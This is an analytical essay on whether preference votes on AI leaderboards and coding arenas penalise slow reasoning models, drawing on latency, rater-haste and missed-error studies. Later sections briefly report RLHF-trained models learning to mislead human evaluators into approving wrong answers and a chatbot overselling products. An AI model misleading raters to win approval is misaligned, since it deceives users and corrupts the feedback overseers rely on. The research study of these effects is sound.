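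### Routers that answer sooner

High scores do not require long waits. Arena trained a router called Max on more than 5 million votes to send each prompt to the model likely to do best. A version with no latency target reached the top of the leaderboard with 1,500 points. Another version, designed for speed as well as quality, scored 1,495, and its first token arrived more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model's.

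A 5-point gap means the slower router would win about 50.7% of votes against the faster one. Arena made the faster one the default for ordinary chat, where users talk to one model and don't vote. The company apparently thought the time saved mattered more than the 5 points.

We can't tell from the scores whether raters favored the fast router partly for its speed. Suppose its answers took 10 seconds in total and a rival's took 26. If raters could see the difference and c (the penalty for a doubled wait) were 0.10, speed alone would be worth about 24 points. The router's text could then be 24 points weaker than its score suggests, but if raters ignored speed, the score would need no such correction.

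Arena reported that a later version of the Max router produced its first token more than 9 seconds sooner than the next-best text model. On prompts that include images, the router scored 3 points higher than the best model and was more than 20 seconds faster.

### What Arena's visitors can see

How much speed could affect these scores depends on whether visitors can tell which model is slower. Arena's public instructions leave this unclear. Its November 2026 guide to anonymous battles explains how to vote, but not whether the two answers start together or whether a visitor can vote before both are finished.

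Arena streams text answers and judges its router on them by time to first token. For coding, it uses total time because visitors see the output only when it is complete. But if Arena waits for both models before it shows any text, as compar:IA does, visitors can't tell which one spent longer reasoning.

According to Arena (2026), an experiment in February gave some visitors a "Get fast response" button, which could appear while both answers were loading. Pressing it replaced the models with faster ones. The button disappeared once text began to stream.

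The button could cause selective voting that helps or hurts slow models. If impatient visitors use it most, the remaining votes on slow models come from more patient people, which should help those models. If visitors use it mainly on hard prompts, fewer votes are cast on the comparisons that reasoning models are most likely to win. Arena has not published enough about the experiment to show which effect was larger, or whether either was big enough to matter.

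Arena corrects its scores for some influences other than text quality. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary chat sessions into battles, and in May it began counting those votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and another towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each to the Bradley-Terry model. The changelog lists no correction for response time from late April to late October 2026. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the Bradley-Terry model is easy to extend with extra features, so such a correction would be technically simple if Arena recorded the waits.

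### What the 0.63 for reasoning models means

Two economic analyses of Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 include a separate term for reasoning models. Because the analyses also adjust for each answer's style and the model's benchmark scores, this term measures whether people like reasoning models more or less than their measured ability would predict.

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found that reasoning models were among the most popular overall, but less popular than non-reasoning models with the same benchmark scores. The gap was 0.25 to 0.37 log-odds, which means a reasoning model would win 41 to 44% of votes in such a matchup. Caoui attributes the gap to slow responses, although he notes that the voting data contain no latency figures.

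Another plausible explanation is that reasoning raises scores on maths and coding tests more than it improves everyday answers. A reasoning model would then look less popular than its scores predict, however fast it is. Caoui's results give this some support. When he replaced a single intelligence score with separate scores for knowledge and coding, the penalty fell from 0.37 to 0.25. The answers and the waits were the same in both analyses, so about a third of the apparent penalty depended on how he measured ability.

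Even with the penalty at its largest, a model would gain votes overall if reasoning raised its score on the 100-point intelligence index by more than about 11 points. In the same analysis, 10 extra points on that index were worth 0.34 log-odds.

In the second analysis, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (November 2026), Fradkin, Si and Zervas fitted a model of individual preferences to 115,396 English-language votes. They also had another AI model score the accuracy of every answer, so their estimates compare answers that are equally accurate and similar in style.

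Their estimate of the average effect for reasoning models is −0.05, with a standard error of 0.07, which is too close to zero to show a preference either way. The 0.63 they also report for reasoning models, with a standard error of 0.09, is a standard deviation. It measures how much tastes differ from one user to another, rather than a strong average preference for reasoning.

The two numbers together imply that users are nearly evenly split, with about 47% leaning towards reasoning models and 53% away from them. If the answers and models were otherwise alike, a user at the average would choose the reasoning model 49% of the time. A user one standard deviation above the average would choose it 64% of the time, and a user one standard deviation below, 34%.

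Some of the people who lean away may dislike waiting, while others may dislike something about how reasoning models write that the style measures don't capture. Fradkin and colleagues had no latency data, so they could not separate these groups. They also treated each vote as coming from a different person, so the 0.63 may partly reflect the same people wanting different things at different times, such as a quick fact in the morning and a careful plan in the afternoon.

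The average's 95% interval, about −0.19 to +0.09, still limits how large a general penalty could be. If reasoning models took six times as long as the others, the lower end would correspond to a c of about 0.07. This limit assumes that nothing else about reasoning models attracts or repels voters. The penalty for waiting could be larger if, for example, people also credited these models for depth that the accuracy score missed.

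### What a narrow lead can hide

Reasoning models hold most of the top places on the leaderboard, so visitors are not voting them down overall. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 text models with more than 9.2 million votes in total. Of the top 15, 13 carried a label for a reasoning-effort setting, such as "High" or "Max". The leader was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its High setting, with 1,527 points.

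But this doesn't show that reasoning caused their high rankings, because the top models are also among the newest and most capable. Comparisons between versions of the same model are more useful, and their results are mixed.

| Model | Rank with more reasoning | Rank of the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 128 | 153 |
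| Claude Sonnet 4 | 169 | 186 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 165 | 141 |
| Qwen3-235B (2507) | 173 | 136 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 194 | 183 |

The three older Claude models in this list also appeared on Showdown, where thinking gave them no advantage even before any adjustment. On Arena, the thinking versions rank higher. The two sites have different users and prompts, and possibly different displays, so the disagreement can't be attributed to any one of these. A general dislike of waiting also can't, by itself, explain why extra reasoning goes with a higher rank for Claude and a lower one for Grok 4 Fast. Answer quality or waiting time must also differ between these models.

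Where reasoning does raise a model's score, the gain is often small. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each score 7 points higher at the High setting, enough to win 51% of votes against the same model's other version. The text itself could have improved much more than these scores reflect.

Suppose the High setting took six times as long and visitors could see the difference. If they didn't care about the wait, its answers would also win 51% at equal waits. If c were 0.10, the wait would be lowering its score by 45 points, and its answers would win 57% at equal waits. If visitors favored the longer wait, with a c of −0.10, its answers would win only 45%. The leaderboard would show a 7-point lead in all three cases.

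## Coding comparisons that hide speed and coding comparisons that show it

Arena has not made clear whether its visitors can tell which of two models is slower, but two coding platforms have published their rules. Copilot Arena showed neither suggestion until both were ready, while Windsurf's Arena Mode let programmers vote as soon as one answer was finished. Fast models had no clear advantage on Copilot Arena, but on Windsurf several of them beat slower, more capable models. Early voting may not explain the difference, because the platforms also had different users, models and tasks.

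### Copilot Arena lost votes to waiting

Copilot Arena was a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. When a programmer stopped typing, it suggested two ways to continue the code, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepted the top suggestion, pressing Shift+Tab accepted the bottom one, and continuing to type rejected both. Each acceptance counted as a vote. Over three months, Chi and colleagues collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users on ten models.

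Chi and colleagues found that the longer a pair of suggestions took to appear, the less likely programmers were to accept either one. Longer waits therefore reduced the number of votes the platform collected, but because it held back the faster suggestion until both were ready, programmers could not tell which model had caused the delay.

Arena, which hosted the leaderboard, offered another reason users didn't necessarily prefer faster models. The extension requested suggestions only after a pause in typing, when a programmer may have been in less of a hurry.

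The extension served 4.5 million suggestions but received only about one vote for every 390, and programmers may have typed past many suggestions before they appeared. Programmers have to pause longer to see a slow pair, so votes on slow pairs may come more often from moments when they were stuck. If some models are especially good at helping in such moments, this selective voting could bias the scores.

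### Showing faster pairs more often

To lose fewer votes, Chi and colleagues made the software favour pairs that were likely to be fast. It chose models i and j with probability

P(i, j) = exp(θij / τ) / (sum of exp(θkl / τ) over all pairs)

Here θij is a score for the pair. The researchers used past response times to find scores that would shorten the expected wait, so faster pairs scored higher. A higher temperature, τ, makes the scores matter less. If one pair scores 5 points higher than another, the software shows it 148 times as often when τ is 1, 2.7 times as often when τ is 5, and 1.6 times as often when τ is 10. Chi and colleagues used values between 5 and 10, so slow pairs still appeared regularly. The median wait was 1.07 seconds, down from 1.61 seconds when the software chose all pairs equally often.

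Slow models appear in fewer comparisons under this method. A pair takes as long as its slower member, so all nine of the slowest model's possible pairs are slow, whereas a fast model also has fast pairs. The loss of coverage was small on Copilot Arena, where every model received at least 2,000 votes and the average was about 2,300, counting each vote once for each of the two models compared. With 2,000 votes instead of 2,300, a score's margin of error is about 8% wider. The score shouldn't fall, because the software picked pairs without considering the programmer's code.

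None of the ten models in Copilot Arena wrote out reasoning before its suggestion, and the method would work less well with one that did. If a model reasoned for 20 seconds, all its pairs would arrive far too late for autocomplete, so the software would rarely show them or programmers would type past them. We therefore can't tell from Copilot Arena's votes whether impatience makes programmers vote against careful reasoning.

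### Speed changes which suggestions programmers see

The link between slow pairs and lost votes is only a correlation, since slow pairs may also have contained worse suggestions. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports a similar pattern for CodeCompose, Meta's internal coding assistant. Developers accepted a smaller share of suggestions when latency was higher. They were happy with suggestions that appeared within 300 to 500 milliseconds, but not with ones that took more than a second.

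Meta later ran randomised experiments on tens of thousands of engineers. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of changes that cut the median wait from 2 seconds to 0.75 seconds for multi-line suggestions and from 0.44 to 0.28 seconds for single-line suggestions. Engineers accepted 16% more characters as a result.

Much of this gain probably came from suggestions that engineers would otherwise never have seen. CodeCompose drops a suggestion if the engineer presses another key before it arrives, and at one point 47% of generated suggestions were never shown. In one experiment, a 29% cut in the median wait raised the number of suggestions shown by 26% and the number accepted by 17%. The acceptance rate, which counts only suggestions that stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds, fell by 1%. Dunay and colleagues think that some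 of the extra suggestions were unlikely to be accepted, such as those that appeared one keystroke after the engineer had rejected another.

A different speed-up, which cut the median wait by 74%, raised the acceptance rate by 8%, so speed may also make people more willing to accept suggestions. But engineers accepted about 29% of both single-line and multi-line suggestions, even though the multi-line ones took much longer to appear. The longer wait doesn't seem to have made engineers much less likely to accept a suggestion once it was on the screen.

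Pausing before showing a code suggestion can raise the acceptance rate. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) studied nine developers who used an assistant in three successive phases. The developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions without an added pause, 15.4% after a fixed pause, and 18.6% when the pause adapted to their recent behaviour. The adaptive pauses lasted between 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. Rejections without reading fell from 8.3% to 0.36%.

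The pause gave these developers time to finish typing, so fewer suggestions interrupted them. They were not rewarding the model for being slow. Most had never used an AI plugin in their editor, so practice may explain part of the rise from one phase to the next. The acceptance rate can also rise without developers accepting more code. Al Awad and colleagues report a 75% reduction in wasted calls to the model. If the number of suggestions fell by as much, the developers went from accepting 4.9 of every 100 suggestions to about 4.7 of the remaining 25.

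Acceptance rates are hard to compare between tools for the same reason. JetBrains, which makes programming software, filters the completions its cloud service suggests. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that the service shows only a third of the completions that still match the code when they are ready, and that programmers accept about 30% of the ones shown. A stricter filter could raise that rate without improving the model.

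### Windsurf counted the first good answer as the better one

Cognition launched Arena Mode in January 2026 inside Windsurf, its code editor. Two agents, models that can edit files and run commands by themselves, work on the same request in separate copies of the project. According to Windsurf's help page, *Arena Mode*, the user clicks an "X is better" button to continue with one agent's work and discard the other's. When the software picks the models, it hides their names until the user chooses.

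Cognition's launch announcement, *Wave 14* (2026), defends early voting by arguing that a fast model does more than save time on a single answer. It also lets a programmer correct it and ask again, and three short exchanges may produce better code than one long request to a slower model. This doesn't make the fast model's first answer better, but a reward model trained on the vote would score it as better.

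After a week and 40,000 votes, Cognition reported that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok Code Fast beat Gemini 3 Pro, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro also did better at its Low reasoning setting than at High, and GPT-5.2 did better at Low than at Medium. A product manager at the company concluded that "the people want speed".

The comparisons between reasoning settings are the most relevant to careful reasoning, because they involve the same model. But it doesn't take many early voters to reverse such a result. Suppose programmers who read both answers would choose the one with more reasoning 55% of the time. If everyone who votes early picks the quicker answer, it wins overall once just over 9% of users vote early:

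0.55 × (1 − 0.091) ≈ 0.50

If the extra reasoning would win only 52% of votes on quality, about 4% of users always voting for the faster answer is enough to erase its lead. The upsets could therefore happen even if a large majority of users wait for both answers and judge them on quality.

They are also compatible with no demand for speed, if the extra reasoning didn't improve the code. Cognition says that for perhaps the majority of tasks, either the first result was good enough for speed to decide the vote or the slower answer wasn't good enough to make up for its delay. Its published results don't separate early votes from votes cast after both agents had finished, so we can't tell how often each happened.

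### Who voted, and on which tasks

Windsurf users could choose which kind of contest to enter. The Frontier group paired highly capable reasoning models, the Fast group paired fast models, and the Hybrid group mixed the two. Users could also pick the models themselves. Random contests between a fast model and a frontier model therefore came from the Hybrid group, whose users may have been more interested in speed than those who chose Frontier. Cognition also made all three groups free for the first week, which may have attracted people who were trying out models rather than doing their usual work.

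Cognition published no breakdown by task with its first results, and win rates can depend heavily on the task. Chi and colleagues compared votes on website and server code with votes on algorithms, and found that the win rate differed by more than 16.6 percentage points in 31% of matchups between models. When they compared Python with other programming languages, it differed by that much in only 7%.

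Rankings can also differ between tasks when the display rule stays the same. Copilot Arena had a second leaderboard for edits, which programmers requested by highlighting code and describing the change they wanted. Like the autocomplete version, it showed neither answer until both were ready. GPT-4o-mini was much worse than every other model at autocomplete, but Chi, Chen and colleagues ranked it third of six for edits after about 3,000 votes (*Code Editing in Copilot Arena*). So the rankings from Copilot Arena and Windsurf could have differed substantially even if both had used the same display rule.

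Users of the edit tool also tended to prefer shorter responses, unlike the chat users in most earlier research. Chi and colleagues warn that this could reflect which models happened to write briefly. If the preference is real, the longer answers that come from reasoning may not help a model win back votes in coding, though they might on compar:IA.

Cognition's commercial interest is another reason for caution. Its own model, SWE-1.5, beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in the first results. Early voting suits SWE-1.5 well because it is so fast. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025), it writes up to 950 tokens per second, 13 times as fast as Claude Sonnet 4.5. At those speeds, 2,000 tokens take SWE-1.5 about 2 seconds and Sonnet about 27.

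### The final Windsurf scores favour slower models

The last version of the leaderboard, which Devin published under the product's new name on 30 June 2026, gives a different impression from the early upsets. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 1,098 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 1,081 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1,058. Two fast models scored lowest, GPT-5.3-Codex Spark with 914 and Grok Code Fast 1 with 911. The gap between first and last implies that Opus 4.6 would win about 75% of votes against Grok Code Fast 1, even though users could vote early.

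Comparisons between models from the same company are more useful here because they remove some of the other differences. The intervals below are approximate because they combine the published margins of error on the assumption that the errors are independent.

| Slower model | Faster model | Slower model's lead, in points | 95% interval | Slower model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +43 | +8 to +78 | 56% |
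| GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex Spark | +45 | +1 to +89 | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | −16 | −56 to +24 | 48% |

The slower model leads in two of the three pairs, and Gemini 3 Flash's small lead in the third could be chance. A general preference for speed over quality would have produced the opposite result in the Claude and GPT pairs. The slower models might still have won by more if everyone had waited for them, so these scores don't rule out a sizeable speed effect.

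Some of the early results also looked less secure by June. Haiku 4.5 now led GPT-5.2 by only 4 points, far less than either model's margin of error. Opus 4.6's early lead over Opus 4.5 was statistically significant, but its final lead of 17 points could be due to chance. Kimi K2.6 placed fifth, but its margin of error was 65 points in each direction, so that rank is almost meaningless.

The final table has no separate entries for the Low, Medium and High settings and none for SWE-1.5, so it can't be used to check the most interesting early findings. According to a note, some model tiers never appeared on the leaderboard.

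### Reasoning models lead when the display hides speed

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes another chat site for comparing code, which runs the code from both models so that users can try out the resulting game or web page. To keep speed from influencing votes, the site shows neither result until both models have responded and both programs have run.

Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o1-mini, ranked highest among ten models after 4,731 votes. This fits the idea that reasoning models do well when raters can't see how slow they are. But o1, a larger reasoning model from the same company, ranked in the middle with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers. Zhuo and colleagues did not test the same models with their speed visible. They also counted only conversations with at least two exchanges in which code had run, which may have excluded the least patient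 users.

Such filters are common in coding data. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces a set of 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI agents and keeps only votes from people who spent one to ten minutes with the sites. A filter like this would probably remove many early votes like those Windsurf counted.

### Longer agent runs win, among those that finish

The best data on long waits come from *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models over four months. On the site, two agents analyse a user's own dataset and each produces a full report. A run took 12 minutes on average. Users could see when one agent had finished and could stop the other, so they had at least some idea of which was faster.

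The longer run won 69.3% of the time. Agents that did more work may simply have written better reports, so Sun and colleagues adjusted for which models were competing and for eight other features, including the number of words, figures and tables. A run one standard deviation longer still had 1.59 times the odds of winning (95% interval 1.29 to 1.99). But these counts don't measure whether an analysis was correct, so longer runs may have won because they were more careful in ways the counts missed.

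Few users said speed had decided their vote. Of the 1,751 votes that came with reasons, users cited a more complete analysis in 60.9% and a faster one in 11.1%.

Three AI judges provide a useful comparison because they never had to wait. On a sample of 500 pairs, people chose the faster run 37.4% of the time and the judges chose it 31.1% of the time on average, a difference of about 49 Elo points. Impatience could explain the difference, but so could the judges' stronger preference for runs with more tool calls (steps in which an agent runs code or opens a file), which tend to take longer.

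The votes also exclude many of the clearest signs of impatience. Sun and colleagues analysed only completed comparisons, which left out cases where a user stopped one run after its rival had finished. Of these stops, 80.6% came within ten minutes, though this figure doesn't measure how many users stopped a run. On Windsurf, a user who lost patience at the same point could have voted for the finished answer, which would lower the slower model's score.

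A model's name is also a poor guide to how long it takes. On DSArena, third-placed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a median run of 19.2 minutes, compared with 14.1 for first-placed Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 for second-placed GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Seconds of autocomplete and minutes of agent work

Waits in autocomplete and waits in agent work are not comparable, because they affect the programmer differently. A programmer using autocomplete hasn't asked for a suggestion and can keep typing without one. If a suggestion comes a second late, the code may have changed and the suggestion may no longer fit, so a programmer who ignores it isn't necessarily impatient.

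Someone who gives a task to an agent usually still wants the result when it arrives. The drawback of a slow agent is what happens during the wait. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Ten of them often watched the agent for mistakes, though this could feel like wasted time, and 11 reported switching to other work. The participants found the length of a wait hard to predict, and one said that a task might take five seconds or an hour.

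Cognition has a similar concern about agents that are too slow to keep a programmer's attention. It calls this range the "Semi-Async Valley of Death" and designed Windsurf to avoid it. Speed may matter more to these programmers than to people who hand over a long analysis and come back later. Someone who returns after both agents have finished may not know which finished first, and early voting would not affect their vote.

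Companies that use agents seem to tolerate slow ones when nobody has to wait for them. In a survey reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), latency was a critical obstacle for only 14.8% of deployed agents and a marginal issue for 59.3%. In 15 of 20 detailed case studies, the agents worked in the background. Latency was still a serious problem for agents that had to respond in real time. These answers come from the teams that build and run the agents, and those teams may tolerate delays more than the people who use the agents do.

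The voting equation hides this difference if we use the same c, the penalty for a doubled wait, for both settings. Going from 1.07 to 1.61 seconds and going from 8 to 12 minutes are both about 0.6 of a doubling. We therefore shouldn't use an estimate of c from one kind of tool to correct votes on the other.

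## What raters miss when they read and vote quickly

A rater who tolerates a long wait may still vote after a glance. That rater can miss much of the benefit of careful reasoning, which is correctness, because a wrong answer can look as good as a right one until someone checks it.

A rater who doesn't check gives a careful answer little credit, so even a slight dislike of waiting can decide the vote. In the earlier example, the careful answer would win 65% of votes at equal waits, but it takes 30 seconds and its rival takes 5. Suppose that only 30% of raters check the answers and the rest can't tell them apart. The careful answer then wins 54.5% at equal waits. If c, the penalty for each doubling of the wait, is 0.10, it wins only 48%, compared with 59% if everyone checks. A c of about 0.07 cancels its lead, compared with 0.24 if everyone checks.

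The 30% figure is an assumption. Researchers have measured how long raters take and how often people miss errors, but rarely when raters are choosing between a careful answer and a quick one.

### How long a vote takes

On Copilot Arena, programmers took a median of 7 seconds to accept a suggestion once the pair appeared, with medians of 6 seconds for the top suggestion and 9 seconds for the bottom one. Chi and colleagues take the 7-second median as a sign that users considered both suggestions, but 86% of votes went to the top one, even though the software put the two models in random order.

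The random order keeps this habit from favouring one model, but the habit makes the votes a weaker measure of quality. If 72% of votes went to the top suggestion regardless of its content, and the rest split evenly between the two positions, the top one would get 86% overall. A model that would win 65% of votes based on quality would get only 54%. This is a rough calculation, since some programmers may have read the top suggestion carefully and found it good enough.

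Seven seconds may be enough to judge a few lines of code, but longer texts take more time. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators rated pairs of roughly 500-word stories on six qualities. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Reading both stories in 108 seconds would require a speed of about 555 words a minute and leave no time for the ratings. The researchers kept the ratings of one especially fast annotator, a professional reader, after checking that they didn't distort the overall results.

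Speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes three annotators who labelled the sentiment of tweets. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but they spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on. They also gave the same label in longer runs as the work went on, which could be a sign of habit. Judging the mood of a tweet also requires much less checking than finding an error in a proof.

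### What careless votes do to a ranking

Some participants in an experiment for *HoT* (2025) answered most of their ten questions properly, then chose at random near the end to finish quickly. They had up to two minutes per question to judge whether an AI's answer was correct. The researchers discarded responses that took less than 5 seconds.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated the effect of careless votes on a leaderboard. They replaced 10% of 55,000 public Chatbot Arena votes, covering 64 models, with random ones. Of the three models they tracked, one rose from 39th to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st, and one stayed at 21st. They had no way to estimate how many real votes are careless.

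Random votes can move a model several places in the ranking without changing its expected score much. If 10% of votes are random, a model that would otherwise win 65% of its comparisons wins 63.5% and loses about 11 Elo points. Neighbouring models are often less than 11 points apart, and the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so chance could easily change their ranks.

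Careless votes do more damage if they all favour the faster answer than if they are random. If 10% of raters always chose the first answer to finish, a slower model that would otherwise win 65% of votes would win 58.5%, a loss of about 48 Elo points. Collecting more votes would average out the random ones but would not reduce this loss.

Careless votes are also hard to identify, because even attentive people disagree. For *Search Arena* (2025), which compares AI models that search the web, three experts reviewed a sample of 100 votes. Excluding ties, they agreed with users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from careless users and some from differences in taste.

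Zhao and colleagues recruited four committed computer science students and gave them unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More time won't produce a consensus on questions like these, but it should help more when an answer contains an error that a rater could find.

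### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approve wrong answers under a time limit. Thirty-five evaluators had 3 minutes to judge each AI answer to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens. To read the whole passage in that time, they would have had to read about 1,300 words a minute. Ten students with programming experience had 10 minutes to judge each program, and could write and run tests.

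The evaluators judged answers from models before and after RLHF, the training method based on preference labels. The table gives the share of wrong answers they approved.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgments of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

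Wen and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made the models better at misleading people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model never received the passages, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it.

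Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model in one of the three settings. Training then raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, but their results make the increase after RLHF weak evidence about ordinary training. The problems don't affect the finding that human evaluators approved 30 to 47% of wrong answers even before RLHF, because the evaluators did have the passage.

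We can't tell how many of these mistakes came from the time limit, because everyone doing the same task had the same limit. They also had the same bonus scheme, which paid more for correct judgments, so we can't tell how much that mattered either. The evaluators used the full 3 minutes on the passage questions, which suggests that more time might have helped. On programs, they took about 9 of their 10 minutes.

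Good pay and a direct request to judge correctness don't guarantee that people find errors either. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 24 professionals $70 an hour to judge whether AI answers to 15 critical-thinking questions were correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had left the reasoning unchanged but made the conclusion wrong. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. The study had only seven wrong answers across three lengths, so the advantage of medium answers is uncertain. The longest answer was only 150 words, so participants missed many errors in texts they could have read in under a minute.

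People may not read the reasoning they are shown. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment with an attention test hidden inside an AI's explanation. Most participants failed the test, and in 44.8% of cases they spent less than 5 seconds on the explanation. They still did fairly well on the task, for which they also had the underlying data.

### More time and better tools

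Researchers have to vary how much time people get in order to measure the effect of hurrying. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The experts worked under a time limit for half of the images.

When time was limited, the experts relied more on the AI's estimate. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment about 7% of the time. The time limit didn't make this happen more often, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The experiment supports the idea that hurried people check less and accept more AI output. It doesn't show which of two AI answers they would choose, since a hurried rater could accept either.

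Better tools can help people check, although the gains may be small. In *CANDY* (2025), people judged the accuracy of Chinese news claims. Those with both an AI model and web search did better than those with only the model, by 0.7 to 6.3 percentage points depending on their education and the period the claims came from. Participants were checking news rather than rating AI answers, so the benefit for preference labels could be larger or smaller.

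A faster way of judging can be more accurate. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from different prompts, designed to produce three levels of quality. Lawyers picked the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time when they chose between two. Scoring documents against a detailed checklist took more than twice as long, and the scores put a pair in the intended order only 54.2% of the time.

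This is good evidence against treating every quick preference label as poor. However, the lawyers changed their method as well as their speed, so the result doesn't show that they would choose equally well with half the time. In addition, the differences in quality came from the prompts and may have been easier to notice than a single wrong citation in an otherwise excellent document.

### Hurried raters may still prefer long answers

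On compar:IA, an answer twice as long as its rival won about 10 percentage points more often. If hurry only made people avoid reading, short answers should have won. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or wordy. A rater who doesn't check an answer may take its length as a sign that it is thorough.

Hurry could therefore help a reasoning model that writes long answers. A model that reasons out of sight for 40 seconds and then gives a short, correct answer is worse off, because the rater has waited, sees little sign of the work, and may not notice that the other answer is wrong. This is an inference from separate findings about waiting, length and missed errors. The experiments on missed errors did not ask people to choose between a slow, careful answer and a quick one.

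### Ratings before and after the outcome is known

Some errors become clear only after a person acts on the answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings before and after they learned the outcome. In the study, 200 people shopped for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They couldn't see whether a product had the feature, so they had to ask a chatbot.

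Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on labels given immediately after a conversation, and the other half used one trained on labels given after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. A language model gave both sets of labels in place of human raters, but real people gave the ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Labels used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
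|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same at first, but the ratings differed by more than a point once people knew whether they had bought the right product. The first chatbot tended to make products sound better than they were. Nobody compared the two directly, but judging by the initial ratings, a vote at that stage would probably have been close to even.

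Participants needed another source of information to find the missing feature. Reading the chatbot's answers more slowly wouldn't have revealed it, so hurry didn't cause these mistakes. A rater who asks about an unfamiliar subject has the same problem, and so does a programmer who accepts code with a bug that appears only with unusual input. An extra minute of reading may reveal a contradiction in an answer, but these raters would have to look up the facts or run the code.

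## How a speed effect could reach a trained model

Whether a speed effect in the votes teaches a model to reason less depends largely on how a developer uses the votes in training. A reward model can learn about a wait only from traces of it in the response's wording. Training directly on users' live reactions can penalise the delay itself. A company can also respond to impatience without any training, by changing the default model or setting.

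### What a reward model learns about length

Longer answers take longer to write, so length is the most obvious trace of a wait. Let ℓ be the base-2 logarithm of an answer's length, which rises by 1 each time the text doubles. Let v be how much raters like each doubling when the waits are equal, and suppose each doubling of the text adds k doublings to the wait. For two answers that differ only in length and in the wait it causes, the voting equation becomes:

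log-odds(A beats B) = v(ℓA − ℓB) − ck(ℓA − ℓB) = (v − ck)(ℓA − ℓB)

A reward model trained on these votes learns v − ck as the value of length. Impatience lowers that value by ck, but the text contains no evidence of this cause.

If the whole wait is spent writing the answer, doubling the text doubles the wait and k is 1. Hidden reasoning makes k smaller. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token answer that follows 40 seconds of reasoning finishes after 46 seconds, and a 600-token answer after 52. The wait grows by only 0.18 of a doubling, so impatience with a reasoning model's long waits would barely change the learned value of length.

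Raters' taste for length is probably larger than this penalty. On compar:IA, an answer twice as long as its rival won about 10 percentage points more often, which is 0.39 in log-odds between evenly matched answers. That figure already includes any penalty for the extra writing time, so it estimates v − ck. If k is 1 and c is 0.08 (the main congestion estimate), v would be 0.47 and impatience would have removed about a sixth of it. If c is 0.18, the higher estimate, impatience would have removed nearly a third. In both cases, a model trained on the votes would still learn to write longer answers.

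In coding, by contrast, v may be negative, since users of Copilot Arena's edit tool tended to prefer shorter responses. A penalty for waiting would then add to an existing preference for brevity.

### Hidden reasoning gets only an indirect push

Developers often hide the reasoning from the model that scores the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the helpfulness reward depends only on the final summary, though the harmlessness reward also covers the reasoning. In *Thinking LLMs* (2024), a judge model similarly scores only the response, but the training pairs also include the preceding thought, so the trained model can learn which thoughts led to better responses.

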